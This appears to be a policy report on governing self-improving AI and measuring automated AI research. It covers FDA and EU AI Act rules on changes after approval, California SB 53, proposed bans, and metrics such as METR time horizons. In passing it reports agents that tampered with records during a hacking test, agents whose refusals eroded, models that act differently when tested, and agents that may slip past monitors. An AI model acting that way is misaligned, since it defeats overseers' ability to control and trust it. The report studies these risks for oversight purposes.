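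Pachocki would set the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so lower is better. A week later, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI's leaders adopted the idea and said that the first limit should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. They also argued for common rules because OpenAI's own pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

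Perplexity is easier to calculate than the speed of research, provided that companies agree on the text and on how to divide it into pieces. But it measures only the model, and much self-modification happens in the scaffold around the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, never changed its model's weights, so the model's perplexity would not have changed either. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other tests, and evaluators would have to rely mostly on those other tests for systems that rewrite their own tools and instructions.

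## How do laws and international proposals treat self-changing AI?

Developers set the thresholds in their own safety frameworks, and they haven't said how much a deployed agent may change before its old test results no longer apply. Regulators of ordinary products handle later changes by approving a plan for them when they approve the product. By contrast, laws on the most capable AI models mostly require developers to publish safety policies and report risks, and neither the EU nor California limits how much AI research a company may automate. Scientists and some legislators have proposed stricter limits, but none is binding yet.

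### Approving a change before it happens

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, normally requires a new application for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule works poorly for software that learns from each month's patients, so Congress added predetermined change control plans to medical device law in December 2022. If the FDA approves such a plan, the manufacturer can make any change that follows it without applying again.

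FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for an AI device describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and installing them, and their likely effects. The guidance covers both changes that people install and changes that software makes automatically, so a device may lawfully modify itself after approval. Although the guidance isn't binding, manufacturers must follow the conditions of an approved plan. According to StarFish Medical, a company that writes about device regulation, FDA presumes that any change outside the plan needs a new application.

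One of the FDA's examples is software that monitors patients in intensive care. A hypothetical plan for such a product might let the manufacturer retrain it on new patient records to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects at least 95 percent of real emergencies in a fixed set of test cases. The table applies this plan to three changes.

| Change | Test result | What the manufacturer may do |
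|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new records | False alarms fall by a third, and the software detects 96% of emergencies | Install it, because it follows the plan |
| Retraining on new records | False alarms fall by two thirds, but the software detects only 93% of emergencies | Keep the old version, or apply for a new authorisation |
| Adding a warning 15 minutes before an emergency | The software predicts 97% of emergencies | Apply for a new authorisation, because the plan didn't include prediction |

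The second change reduces false alarms the most, so a loop that selected only for fewer false alarms would choose it. The plan prevents this by setting a second measure that the manufacturer can't sacrifice to reduce false alarms. The plan doesn't cover the third change, however well it works, because nobody has assessed what doctors would do with an early warning.

FDA rules also limit gradual drift. Manufacturers bring many devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare its new device with the version FDA authorised, as it was before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, each device in a series could rely on a version that FDA had never examined.

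A developer could write a similar plan for a coding agent that saves notes from its work. The developer might test the agent with harmful requests after every 100 notes and delete the latest batch of notes if the agent refused fewer than 95 percent of them. Shao and colleagues' coding agent would have failed that test. A plan for a successor model would be much harder to write, because the developer would have to describe abilities that no one had seen yet.

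### Europe's rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act uses the same idea for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For many systems, providers do this themselves. The Act distinguishes planned changes from substantial modifications. In the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that wasn't foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

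Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, which myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces, a substantial modification requires a new assessment even if the system stays with its current user. But if a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory text, adds that the provider must have assessed those changes in advance. It gives a new software architecture as an example of a change that could require a new assessment. An agent used for a high-risk job could therefore need new assessments very often if it kept rewriting its own scaffold.

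Suppose a hiring tool learns from recruiters' decisions about whom to interview. Its provider could plan and assess in advance how much the tool may change the weight it gives to work experience. If the tool started recommending which employees to dismiss, its purpose would have changed, and the provider would need a new assessment.

The tool could also amplify its own early biases, because recruiters mostly interview the people it ranks highly, and so its past rankings shape the data it learns from. Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. This comes close to regulating self-directed learning, but it concerns biased outputs rather than growing capabilities.

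A working group of businesses that adopted the EU AI Act's rules early complains in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that the definition of substantial modification is vague. The problem is worse when a system changes without anyone deciding to change it. A provider knows when it installs new software, but it may not notice that an agent's notes have gradually weakened the agent's refusals. The Act provides for monitoring after release, which could reveal such a change, but only if the provider measures the right behaviour. Nobody knows yet how well this monitoring will work, because the July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

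### Models that a company keeps for itself

These rules have little effect on a company that uses AI to build more AI. The Act exempts research, testing and development before an AI system or model goes on the market or into service. It also exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. A general-purpose model is on the EU market only once a company supplies it for distribution or use there as part of its business. A model used only inside a Californian office to design its successors therefore appears to fall outside the Act, even if Europeans later use those successors.

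The main guide for the most capable models on the EU market is the July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties behind the Code apply either way, and the Commission's AI Office supervises compliance. Signatories must assess the risk of losing control of a model, and the capabilities they must consider include automating AI research. The Code doesn't set a level at which that capability becomes unacceptable. Each developer defines its own risk tiers, as OpenAI did in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

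California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Later training counts towards the total, so the law covers a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned with another 2 × 10^25, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Rewriting the tools and notes around a frozen model does not add to the total.

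A developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a new or substantially modified model available to a third party, but not when the model stays inside the company. Large developers must, however, publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. They must also send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

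The public can't see those summaries because legislators made them confidential and removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Legislators also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law.

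SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Automated research is not on this list, so a model that tripled the pace of research would count only if it created a foreseeable risk of such an incident. By January 2027, a state agency must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers, but the agency doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

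### Can California enforce a company's own threshold?

SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under it. This could make a voluntary threshold enforceable, but developers choose what to put in those frameworks. OpenAI's fivefold speed-up threshold is in its *Preparedness Framework*, not in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that covers its legal duties, so the state may have no power to enforce OpenAI's promise to halt. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

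A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This rule wouldn't stop a change like Anthropic's removal of its entry-level researcher threshold. The law also leaves developers to decide when they have modified a model enough to require a new transparency report. EU law does define that point, though vaguely.

Developers must report some incidents within 15 days, including incidents inside the company. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The rule excludes deception during tests designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records during the Hugging Face break-in, but they were taking a hacking test. Whether that incident qualifies would depend on what the test was designed to elicit and whether the tampering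 showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper of October 2026, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting on three basic measures: the share of research that AI systems do, the computing power they get for experiments, and how much of each model's improvement comes from the AI systems' ideas. A developer could comply fully with SB 53 without disclosing any of these figures to the state, because the summaries it must submit concern assessments of catastrophic risk.

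### Bills that would go further

Some members of Congress want to ban self-improving AI, at least temporarily. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes Representative Ro Khanna's plan for a Human Control Over AI Act, which would impose a ban until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties. The ban's effect would depend on how the act defined "self-improving". A definition that included any AI contribution to a new model would cover work companies have done for years, while one limited to fully autonomous loops might not cover anything companies do today.

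A broader bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported the bill's introduction in September, along with a plan for a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the bill would also restrict systems that could help create such AI, which could include an automated researcher.

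Until the new department had its staff and safety rules in place, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. This ban would avoid the need to decide which changes are dangerous, but it could stop a developer from retraining a model to make it safer. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. Both versions of the bill are still in committee, and the Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licensing before release.

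Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposes a pause but wants the government to be able to block models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises his outline for legislation, which would require risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access similar to employees'. These measures would cover the period before release far better than SB 53 does. Amodei also wants developers to meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further, and any law would have to define those thresholds.

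*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes preparing for a slowdown without yet committing to one. The government would specify the level at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that exceeded that level would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm. A company would also need a large incentive to give up research that might put it ahead of its rivals.

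### Red lines that bind nobody

In March 2024, scientists from several countries, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, met in Beijing and agreed on a red line against autonomous replication or improvement. Under it, no AI system should be able to improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. The phrase "other AI systems" extends the rule to a model that builds its successor without changing itself. The statement has no legal force, and nobody checks whether companies follow it.

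The red line also leaves "approval" undefined. People approved the Darwin Gödel Machine's goal, test and budget, but a program accepted or rejected each of its rewrites. If approving the whole run is enough, the red line permits almost any run a company chooses to start. If a person must approve each change, it prohibits the kind of research that academics already publish, as well as any agent that updates its own tools unattended.

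The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. It left them to decide what the limits should be and who should enforce them. It is a request for a treaty, so it creates no duties for developers.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) defines two thresholds and recommends safeguards that developers should have ready before reaching each one. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, policymaking and civil society in several countries.

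The first threshold is the point where AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering. A company has reached it if losing its agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. In a simple case, 1,000 people each do *m* times as much work with agents as without them. Removing the agents reduces the total from 1,000*m* to 1,000, while laying off half the staff reduces it to 500*m*. Removing the agents therefore reduces output more when *m* is above 2.

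By that measure, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported would put the company past the threshold, while the smaller gains in METR's survey would not. If the company kept its best people, the layoffs might reduce output by less than half, which would lower the threshold. The definition is still useful because a company could test it by withholding agents from some teams for a few weeks.

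Before that point, Clymer and colleagues want developers to understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models. They also want tools that detect agents misusing computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. These safeguards should work even if the agents try to subvert them, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy.

A company reaches the second threshold when agents could improve to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The improvement must also take less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. That limit is generous, because training runs would need almost four years to grow 100-fold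 even if they grew as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year.

By then, developers should quickly disclose new catastrophic risks to their home governments, including risks from models they use only internally. They should also be able to stop attackers, employees and the AI systems themselves from stealing critical software. Clymer and colleagues don't propose a metric for this threshold because they doubt that anyone could specify in advance what evidence would show that rapid improvement will continue. They describe both thresholds as communication tools, not triggers for action, and companies don't have to follow the paper. They warn that most of the safeguards take more than two years to prepare.

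In 2026 there was still no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*. The institute, a nonprofit, plans to work with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies to develop thresholds and ways to escalate concerns. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first article in the initiative's series, Jackson discusses how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Configurations matter because the same model poses different risks depending on whether it can edit its successor's training code. The institute can't compel anyone to adopt its guidance, so companies or governments would have to write it into their own rules.

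An approved change plan could give the Beijing statement a workable definition of human approval. A regulator could approve the kinds of changes an agent may make, the tests each change must pass, and the results that would end the permission. People wouldn't have to review every rewrite, and a company couldn't claim that approving its own project was enough. As with medical devices, any change outside the plan would need a new application. The regulator would need staff who could judge the tests and access to the company's internal systems. It would also have to set limits for abilities that are harder to measure than missed emergencies in a hospital.

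## How could anyone tell that a threshold has been crossed?

Before a regulator can limit automated AI research, or a company can keep a promise to limit its own, someone has to measure it. All the available ways to measure it have serious flaws. Tests of a model's research skill can give an early warning, but they don't show whether research has sped up. Benchmark trends can show that progress has sped up, but only months later, and they don't show how much of the speedup is due to AI. Companies hold most of the data that could fill these gaps.

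### Eight times the code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared software as in 2021–2024. That doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job.

Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and half on other work, such as choosing questions and interpreting results. If every project needs the two in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double her output. A reader of Kwa's note on these figures pointed out that she would then produce only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code therefore means that researchers now use more code per project, and the extra code is probably less valuable than the code they would have written anyway.

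In a standard economic model of diminishing returns, a researcher who keeps dividing her time equally between coding and other work, but writes eight times as much code, would complete about 2.8 times as much research (the square root of eight). If AI-written code takes twice as many lines to do the same job, she really produces only four times as much code and twice as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried several such models, and in all of them coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Code review is another bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

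Doing more research doesn't speed up progress by the same factor either. Suppose the whole company does 2.8 times as much research, but its software improves only twice as fast because experiments have to wait for chips. If better software and more computing power used to contribute equally to progress, and computing power keeps growing at the same rate as before, the models improve only 1.5 times as fast. The company could truthfully report an eightfold, a 2.8-fold or a 1.5-fold speed-up, but only the last figure would count towards a threshold for the pace of AI progress.

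### Tests of research skill

Researchers can test whether a model can do parts of AI research. RE-Bench sets research engineering problems on which most human experts can make progress in eight hours. PaperBench asks a model to replicate machine-learning papers. CORE-Bench is easier because it supplies a paper's code and data, and the model has to rerun the code and confirm the results. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark 15 months later, meaning that they scored too close to the maximum for it to distinguish better models.

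Newer tests come closer to measuring research judgement. Anthropic compared a model's choice of the next step in a research session with a person's choice. gentic.news reports that the best model's choice was better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. On the hardest open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 points. The comparison with people is useful because choosing what to try next is one of the skills that could limit automated research. But choosing one step is easier than running a project for months, and the result depends on which decisions Anthropic included and how it judged them.

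Anthropic also asks its models to make training code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about threefold to about 52-fold across successive models. The models' skill has improved greatly, but the speed-up depends heavily on how slow the code was to begin with. METR's agents added little to training code that people had already optimised, and a company's own code is probably more like that.

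*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists further weaknesses of such tests. Unlike the tests, real research has ambiguous goals and requires coordination across projects. Test problems taken from public sources may have been in the model's training data. Results can change with the scaffold, so a developer that tests a model with poor tools may underestimate it. Most of these tests also measure a model working alone, although most researchers work alongside models.

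One proposed test is to give the same research tasks to people, AI systems and mixed teams. If AI systems did better alone than with people, that would suggest a company could automate more of the work. If mixed teams did best, it might be because people caught the AI's mistakes, or just because people and AI did separate parts of the task. Such trials are expensive, and results are hard to compare from year to year because the participants differ. Even a perfect test would measure what a model can do rather than how a company uses it, so a model could pass months before research sped up.

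### METR's time horizon and its ceiling

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, was meant to solve the problem of models outgrowing benchmarks. It puts tasks of a few seconds and tasks of many hours on one scale. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds in 2019, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 4 hours and 49 minutes in late 2025. METR originally found that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's revised estimates, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

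METR is running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. Anthropic quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which is near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. If horizons grow tenfold a year, the successor to a model with a 16-hour horizon would reach 160 hours, or four working weeks, within a year. To measure that, METR would need tasks of that length and experts willing to spend a month on each attempt. One critic proposed a two-month horizon as a trigger for OpenAI, which would be about 20 times the present limit.

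The measurements are also imprecise near the limit. METR's range of plausible values for Opus 4.5 extended beyond 20 hours, which it attributed to limited data. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon fell to 27 minutes when METR required an 80 percent success rate. A company that wants to leave agents unsupervised may care more about the 27-minute figure, since a model that fails half its tasks needs someone to find the failures.

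The tasks are also tidier than real research. METR scored their messiness on a 16-point scale, on which an unclear goal or a need for outside context raises the score. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a 2025 commentary from Second Thoughts, reports that the longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found similar trends for its tidier and messier tasks, which is somewhat reassuring, but none of its tasks were as messy as writing a research paper.

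### Asking people and timing them

The simplest way to learn whether AI speeds up research is to ask researchers. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, while the median worker reported working three times as fast. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for things they otherwise wouldn't have done. If a chart takes one hour with AI instead of three, the work is three times as fast, but it adds little value if nobody needed the chart.

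Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about fourfold. By October, average estimates in informal polls had reached about twelvefold with the best internal model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says this was double the figure from a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain isn't the same as the company's.

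In a review published in May, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the results gave little information about the overall risk. Coarse questions matter near a threshold because they can hide a large change. If the only choices were "less than double", "two to five times" and "more than five times", a rise from 2.1 to 4.9 times wouldn't show up in the answers. Surveys are more useful for comparing groups that answer the same question, such as safety and capabilities teams, although the groups may still exaggerate by different amounts.

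A controlled trial does not rely on people's impressions. Researchers take a list of real tasks, randomly choose which ones a developer may do with AI, and compare how long the two groups of tasks take. The table shows METR's (2026) results for experienced open-source developers.

| Trial | Change in time when developers could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
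| Late 2025, developers from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Late 2025, newly recruited developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Taking 18 percent less time means working about 1.2 times as fast, far below the multiples reported in surveys. But both of the later intervals include zero effect, and the trial probably missed some of the largest gains. Developers who rely on AI may refuse to take part if they could be randomly assigned to work without it, or may leave out the tasks where it helps most. METR concluded that AI had probably sped these developers up, but that this selection made it unclear by how much. The problem gets worse as AI becomes more useful. Timing single tasks also makes less sense when one person supervises ten agents at once.

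### What a company's own records can show

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure how much research AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution to use without a person. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

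Anthropic classified its work using Slack messages and other internal records. AI led less than 1 percent of it in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. Over 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings, so a new model could change these figures by rating the same work differently. Rating an old sample again with each new model would reveal any such shift.

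A larger problem is that AI's share of tasks can rise without AI taking over anything people used to do. If a company does 1,000 research tasks and AI leads 10 of them, AI's share is 1 percent. If cheap agents then take on 340 tasks that nobody would have bothered with before, the share rises to 26 percent, although people still lead the same 990. The index would be more informative if Anthropic tracked a fixed set of important kinds of work, such as designing the main training run, and reported who led each one.

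Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures that could be checked against one another. A company could report how its researchers spend their time, which actions AI may take without approval, and how much of its computing power runs AI agents. It could also report the share of its research budget spent on computing, which should rise as AI replaces staff but also rises when chips get more expensive. Combining measures can reveal more than any one alone. For example, if AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while people find more defects in its work, the company may be automating faster than it can supervise.

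### The slope of a combined index

Thresholds for the pace of progress need a measure of capability that doesn't stop at the top of one benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index provides one by estimating a capability *c* for each model and a difficulty *d* for each benchmark. hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a simple version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

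1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*(*c* − *d*)))

Here *s* is how sharply scores rise with capability. If *s* is 0.1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent, and one 10 points more capable scores 73 percent. But moving from 40 to 50 points above the difficulty raises the score only from 98.2 to 99.3 percent, so a saturated benchmark is almost useless for measuring how fast models are improving. The index addresses this by linking easy benchmarks to hard ones through models tested on both, but it still depends on people continuing to write hard benchmarks.

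Anthropic's own version of the index draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to hugobowne's *Epoch AI*. Few benchmarks connect the internal results to the public ones, so scores on the two indexes aren't directly comparable. Both indexes favour tasks that are easy to grade, which may also be where AI-assisted research helps most.

Even a good index is slow to show an acceleration. Suppose it has been rising by 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, and the pace doubles to 2.5 a month. Scores then move above the old trend by another 1.25 points each month. If scores are uncertain by 4 points, the difference stays within the noise for 3.2 months. By then the models have gained 8 points, which used to take more than six months.

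| New pace, compared with the old | Gap added each month | Time until the gap reaches 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.625 points | 6.4 months |
| 2 times | 1.25 points | 3.2 months |
| 3 times | 2.5 points | 1.6 months |
| 5 times | 5 points | 24 days |

Real delays could be longer because developers don't finish a new model every day. If they finish one every three months, the first model after the doubling is 3.75 points above the old trend, which is still within the margin, so the change can't be detected until the next model, after six months. A gradual change also takes longer to detect. If the pace rises steadily and takes a year to double, the gap reaches 4 points after almost nine months.

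A 4-point margin of error is realistic for a single model's score. Epoch AI gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of about 134, with a range from 130 to 139. Scores from several successive models reduce the uncertainty, but a single model's score can mislead. By Anthropic's calculation, Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, a later but less capable model, was 1 point above it.

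The choice of baseline also affects the result. A pace of 30 points a year is a doubling if the normal pace is 15, but a 50 percent increase if it is 20. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the choice of analysis. A company that wants its threshold to bind should therefore fix the baseline and the method before it sees the results.

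### Was it AI?

Progress can speed up because a company buys more chips, hires more people or discovers a better method, with or without help from AI. The cause matters for policy because a one-off discovery may give a burst of progress that fades, while AI that improves AI could keep speeding progress up. Anthropic's threshold for the pace of progress also requires automated research to be a plausible major cause of the speedup.

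Recent accelerations have several possible causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *METR Time Horizons* links the faster growth in time horizons to heavier spending on reinforcement learning and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. A developer that raises reinforcement learning from 1 to 30 percent of its computing gets a 30-fold increase that it can't repeat. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers whether one recent jump came from an unusually large amount of training computing.

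A total's growth can also accelerate when the growth of its parts does not. Todd's example is the combined revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. The industry's best benchmark score can likewise start to rise faster when a developer that has always improved faster takes the lead.

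Even with complete data, there may be no single correct figure for AI's share of an increase in research output. Suppose a company doubles its research staff and AI doubles what each person can do, so output rises from 1 to 4. Without AI, output would have risen only to 2, so AI seems responsible for two of the three added units. By the same reasoning, hiring also seems responsible for two, since output would have risen only to 2 without the extra staff. The two shares add up to four units, more than the actual increase, because each change made the other more valuable. Dividing the credit equally is a reasonable convention here, but it doesn't follow from the data.

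Some causes are easier to separate. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest tracking how much less computing power developers need each year to reach the same benchmark score. This removes the effect of larger training runs but doesn't separate AI's contribution from people's. At Anthropic, METR ruled out faster growth in training computing as the cause, but had to estimate AI's share by judgement.

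A company could get better evidence by withholding agents from randomly chosen teams for a few weeks, a trial that could also check Clymer and colleagues' first threshold. The trial could miss slower effects, such as skills people had lost, and would understate AI's contribution if the teams without agents used tools that other teams' agents had built. A company racing its rivals also has little reason to slow some of its teams for an experiment, which is a good argument for making the trial a condition of a threshold.

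### When the system changes after the test

An agent that keeps learning after release may cross a threshold with no new version to prompt another test. To detect this, a developer can keep an exact copy of the system it approved and run the same tests on that copy and on the current system. Any consistent difference shows how far the system has changed. Comparing the current system only with last month's version can miss gradual change. If the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests falls by 1 percentage point a month and the alarm is set for a monthly drop of 2 points, the rate can fall 20 points in 20 months without triggering the alarm. A comparison with the approved copy, using the same 2-point limit, would trigger it in the second month.

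The tests also have to be large enough. Suppose the approved agent refused 99 percent of harmful requests and the current one refuses 95 percent. In a test of 50 requests, the current agent would have a 28 percent chance of failing at most once, in which case the developer would probably miss the change. With 500 requests, the developer should expect about 25 failures, compared with five from the approved agent. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent went wrong within ten rounds, so it makes more sense to test after a certain number of interactions than every quarter.

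An agent with a memory is also harder to test, because it may remember the test. If it saves its solutions to a set of research problems in January, it may score higher on the same problems in June only because it reused them. The developer should test a temporary copy, delete that copy's new memories afterwards and mix fresh problems with the old ones. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual, so the developer should compare the results with records of its real work.

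Testing the same agent with and without its stored notes would show how much those notes improve its research ability or reduce its safety. If the notes are the problem, version records can help the developer find which ones. Suppose an agent passed at version 0 and fails at version 128. The developer can test version 64, then keep halving the range that contains the change, and find the first failing version in seven tests. This works only if the agent keeps failing once it has started to fail. Even then, the search finds the last change needed for the failure, which may be dangerous only in combination with earlier notes.

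Copies of an agent that serve different customers will also develop differently. If 1 percent of 10,000 copies have become unsafe, a random sample of 100 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one unsafe copy. The developer would need to test about 300 to raise that chance to 95 percent. It could improve its odds by concentrating on copies with unusually large memories or permission to change their own tools.

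Anthropic already monitors agents that do its internal research. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August, it analysed over a billion decisions and blocked about 21,000. A separate system reviews records afterwards and is meant to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. Checking actions one at a time can miss gradual change because each action, such as a generous refund, may look acceptable alone. The number of blocked actions is also hard to interpret, since a fall could mean that the agents had become safer or better at avoiding the monitor.

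### Who should do the measuring?

Outsiders can run public benchmarks, count a company's researchers from public information and estimate its computing power. But they can test only the models they can access, and many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to keep their best research models internal. Leaving out internal models already affects measurements. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimated speed-up at Anthropic rose from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times when METR included recent internal models.

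*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast automated AI research, and that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy information that companies release voluntarily. Companies have the data, but they also have an interest in the result, because a high figure may impress investors or trigger a costly safeguard. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that other developers could reproduce its automation index and have third parties validate it. A shared method would help because each company could otherwise choose the definition of "leads" that suited it.

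Outside evaluators with inside access are a better solution, though they depend on the company's cooperation. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for evaluations, but companies give it access and free use of their models. After METR's work at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) described as most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of Anthropic's speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

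That is a good reason to keep some evidence from the public, but not from a government body that can protect it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide one company that was far ahead, so the agency would also need each company's figures. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to admit embedded evaluators, like those in Amodei's outline for legislation, from several organisations. The evaluators could check one another's judgement, and a company would find it harder to replace all of them after a bad result. Their position would be much stronger if they could tell a regulator that a threshold had been crossed without first asking the company what they may disclose.

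## Has any developer crossed its threshold?

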